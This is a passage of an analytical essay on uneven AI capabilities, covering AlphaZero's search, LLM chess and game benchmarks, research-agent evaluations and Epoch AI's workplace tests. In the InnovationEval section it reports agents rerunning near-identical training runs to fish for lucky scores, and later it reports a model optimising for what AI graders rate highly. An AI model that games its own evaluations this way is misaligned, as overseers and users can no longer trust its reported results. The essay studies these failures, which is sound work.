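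In Wellocate, a simulated protein laboratory, Gemini 2.5 Flash explored worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro but selected better, with the same task and interface. This comes closer to the standard, but exploration and selection are both parts of decision-making, so the result doesn't separate decision-making from learning or reasoning.

### Engines that master one game

Game engines seem to be the clearest case of a system that chooses brilliantly and learns poorly. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, started with random weights and the rules of one game. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search program tries out continuations, and at each position it follows the move with the highest score:

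score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the continuations tried after that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and c is a constant. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, and n is the number of times it has tried the move. Like the upper-confidence-bound rule for bandits, the formula adds a bonus for options with few tries. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 64 times. A move with Q = 0.55, P = 0.6 and n = 49 scores 0.65. A move with Q = 0.50, P = 0.3 and n = 11 scores 0.70, so the search tries the second move next.

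AlphaZero trained by playing itself. After each game, the training algorithm adjusted the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves that the search had favoured. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then among the strongest engines, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. But it had trained on about 44 million chess games. A person who played one-hour games for eight hours a day would need about 15,000 years to play that many. DeepMind trained new networks for shogi and Go from scratch, using nothing learned from chess.

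Language models have roughly the opposite profile. They can discuss chess openings at length and follow the rules of a new variant after reading a paragraph, yet they have played much worse than engines. Google DeepMind and Kaggle held a chess tournament for general language models in August 2025. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 four games to none in the final, and Kimi K2 lost in the first round after repeatedly failing to make legal moves. Those models are now old, and a match between two language models doesn't measure how far both are behind an engine.

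Results from 2026 are mixed. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling at Slay the Spire, a deck-building strategy game, to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. OpenAI cites a user whose GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in the sequel, which came out after the model's training cutoff. But the sequel resembles the original, so knowledge of the first game probably helped.

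AI systems that are good at one game haven't always been able to learn another. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game. The models could write down lessons after each attempt, but their performance didn't improve even after 30 trials.

AlphaZero and the language models have opposite strengths and weaknesses, but the comparison is uneven because AlphaZero examines many positions before every move, while a language model in a chess match usually has no search program. If it could run one, it would play much better without any change to its weights. AlphaZero's skill at choosing moves is also confined to the game it trained on, so it is hardly evidence of good decision-making in general. The comparison still shows that being good at a task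 is separate from being quick to learn new ones, a distinction at the centre of Chollet's definition of intelligence.

### A proof and a score of 7.8%

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proved a famous conjecture about graphs while scoring 7.8% on the simple games of ARC-AGI-3. A graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, between some of them. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* shows that every graph without a bridge has a collection of closed loops that together cover each edge exactly twice. A bridge is an edge whose removal would disconnect part of the graph, and loops can't cover it because it lies on none. In a tetrahedron, for example, the four triangular faces form such a collection, because each of the six edges belongs to two faces.

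Recall can't explain either result, because the proof was new and the scored games were private. The other conditions for a dissociation are harder to meet, because the two tests were run differently. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the proof came from a version of the model that ran 64 subagents in parallel and took just under an hour. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the prompt included an instruction not to give up. In the games, a single model played under a generic prompt, and the official harness discarded its reasoning after every action.

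On the public games, OpenAI's two harness settings closed 72% of the 35-point gap between Sol and OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. With the Schema harness, which also made the model test its theories, Sol scored far above that estimate. Most of the original contrast therefore came from the harness.

If Schema is excluded for giving too much help, about ten points remain. That is still odd for a model that had just solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 50 years. But the proof is a single success that OpenAI chose to publish, while the game score is an average over 55 games, including every failure. The scoring also squares an agent's efficiency, so a player who completed every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as the human baseline would also score about 7.8%.

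The remaining weakness seems to have been learning the rules rather than planning moves. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models could solve. After testing GPT-6 Astra, it concluded that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Sol's result is therefore modest evidence that a model can reason well from the information it has but be worse at finding the information it needs.

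### Research agents that finish only the engineering

Research requires both, and agents can now attempt whole projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on InnovationEval, a test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen SDPO. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

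Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. Because it also slowed training a lot, Epoch AI adjusted the figure to 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 reached 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

Both agents also reran nearly identical training runs to get a lucky score. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so it knew they were not evidence for its method. This fault is partly a lack of honesty rather than of ability.

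In later tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper, which describes the missing step, in training. In another experiment, Fable 5 received the paper's text. None of the three matched the original result. Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 started to build it and gave up after several negative experiments. The agents therefore had trouble not only with finding the idea but also with implementing it and deciding when a disappointing result was a reason to stop.

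InnovationEval is hard to interpret because it involves a single human method, which Epoch AI chose after the method had succeeded. Many human researchers with the same 3,000 hours would also have found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues also report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its 2% may partly reflect that restriction.

Kirgis and colleagues used a different method, called a shadow evaluation. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, then asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the tabular data given to a model has changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional computing for experiments and full internet access.

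The agents did all the engineering, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The reviewers found the initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Kirgis and colleagues name five causes, which point to different capacities:

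| Failure | What the agents did | Capacity it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what was good enough | Rejected promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data | Decision-making: when to gather more evidence |
| Uncreative response to problems | Added caveats when reviews criticised the design | Reasoning: finding another explanation or a better test |
| No return to exploration | One agent dropped six approaches in 14 hours and tried no new one in the remaining 110 | Decision-making: exploration |
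| Poor use of resources | Finished with more than half the budget for model calls unspent | Decision-making: planning |
| Drifting from instructions | Exceeded the page limit and ignored rules on exploration time | Memory, or keeping to a goal |

The third column is an interpretation, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the causes. Some see a lack of creativity, and others think the agents became locked into their first conclusions. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, also identified a plain reasoning error. After a few signals inside the model failed to detect changes in the data, the agent concluded that no such signal could work.

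Decision-making still explains most of the results in the table. The agents had another AI review their drafts, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, such as hand-picked examples. The agents therefore had this criticism but didn't change course, which resembles the knowing-doing gap in simpler tasks. However, the AI reviewer listed the serious faults among many trivial ones, so the agents may not have known which mattered most.

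A software fault in the harness forced one agent to restart 14 times and the other five times, and each restart lost some context. To check whether the harness caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-change project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent did better by finding a real dataset, but it also ran underpowered experiments and produced nothing novel. It spent its entire budget for model calls in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. This overspending, together with the earlier underspending, is better evidence of a weakness in planning than underspending by both agents would have been.

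The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. These problems could have changed the scores a little, but they don't explain why agents stopped exploring with days to spare. The contrast between engineering and research judgement is the best supported so far, because it appeared within the same projects and the same harness. But the evidence doesn't include a second system with good judgement and poor engineering, and open-ended research may just be harder than engineering.

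### Work at one institute and work for many clients

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 met 65% of the requirements on average, but all the outputs would have needed to be corrected or redone from scratch. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

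Astra engineered a pilot experiment well but drew a bad conclusion from it. It set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. This was a mistake of abduction, since Astra chose the wrong explanation for an odd result. It may also have failed to check its first answer.

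In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported similar failures the next month. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research work, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

A model's tendencies to rely on its first attempt and to prefer its own output can reinforce each other. A model that makes only one attempt has explored too little, and if it overrates its own work, it has no reason to try again. The preference for its own work is a selection failure, because the model chose the worse option when a better one was available. The repeated rejections of the agents' papers by Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewer are weak evidence against this preference, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that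 rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

In Hong's results, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz similarly reports that, in use, Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. These findings are consistent with a difference between reasoning and judgement. They don't yet show a double dissociation, because a tied overall score doesn't identify a capacity in which Astra is clearly better than Fable.

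The same generation of models looks stronger on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built from real freelance projects. Judges decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

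A model can match professionals on two freelance projects in five and still satisfy Epoch AI on none of its tasks, probably partly because of context. Clients write freelance briefs for strangers, while an employee at Epoch AI has months of experience with its style and standards. But Fable 5.1 saw many of the institute's charts and still produced a cluttered one, which suggests a weakness in learning from examples as well as in judging the result.

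The small number of tasks also matters. Epoch AI's October round had only 11. If GPT-6 Astra had the same 21% chance of success on each as on freelance projects, and the results were independent, it would fail all 11 about 7% of the time. Hong and colleagues had also removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing such tasks makes sense for a benchmark of what models can't yet do, but it pushes the success rate towards zero.

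### Three explanations of uneven profiles

The most direct explanation is training. Developers can reward a model automatically when a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. They have no such check for whether a research idea is worth another week of work, and finding out may take months. This explanation fits Epoch AI's split between defined and open-ended tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues' split between engineering and research. Experiments on exploration support it more directly. Rewarding a small model only for completing tasks raised its success rate but made it explore less, and adding a reward for exploration raised both.

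But automatic checks can't explain all of the progress. People judge the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and scores there have risen about sixteenfold in 13 months. Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over, or developers may be using AI graders for tasks that can't be checked automatically. However, Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants.

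A second explanation is that difficulty for a person is a poor guide to difficulty for a machine. People come to a new grid game with years of experience of moving objects, but few of them can follow a long proof. A model has access to vast amounts of mathematics but receives the grid as numbers instead of a picture, so the proof is easier for it than the game. Kirgis and colleagues give another example, SimpleBench, a set of trick questions that models have yet to master, though they do very well on far more technical tests. Such a model looks uneven when judged by what people find difficult, even if its abilities are quite uniform.

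This probably explains much of the contrast between Sol's proof and its game score. It can't explain why one model does better on one test while a second model does better on another, since both models took the same two tests. It also doesn't explain why a research agent stops with most of its budget left, because stopping early isn't difficult in any ordinary sense.

The third explanation is that the capacities depend on separate mechanisms. In AlphaZero, the search program and the training algorithm are different pieces of software, so DeepMind could switch off training and leave the search running. Language models have one such division, between training and use. Their lack of lasting learning during use is the best example of a missing capacity, because its cause is a known feature of their design.

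There is much less evidence about reasoning and decision-making. Experiments on the internals of small models found directions that matter for judging arguments and hardly affect other tasks, but these experiments did not test choices under uncertainty. The strong common factor in models' benchmark scores suggests that abilities tend to improve together, though shared machinery is only one possible reason. To test whether a model's weak judgement comes from its training or from separate machinery, researchers could train it on many tasks that reward good judgement. If its judgement caught up with its reasoning, the weakness would have come from training. If its judgement still lagged after as much training as its reasoning had received, separate machinery would become more likely.

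### Whether the gaps are closing

Many gaps on fixed tests are closing fast. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months, and the top score on the Remote Labor Index nearly doubled between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. On Epoch AI's staff tasks, the best average rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, although OpenAI's newest model scored no higher than its predecessor.

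A gap can also disappear because the tests have become too easy. Once a model scores 100% on games and nearly 100% on contest mathematics, the two scores are almost equal whatever its real strengths are. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Old tests therefore tend to understate the unevenness that remains. New tests tend to exaggerate it because testers build them around what models still can't do, as Epoch AI did when it removed the chart task.

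The remaining weaknesses are also becoming harder to name. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by which he means a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He finds it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer mainly because of simple errors or invented facts.

An AI system's weak judgement also matters less when people supply the judgement. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research.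 This is compatible with the failures in InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations, where agents had to run a whole project alone. At a company, researchers can choose the questions, drop the bad ideas and leave the engineering to the agents.
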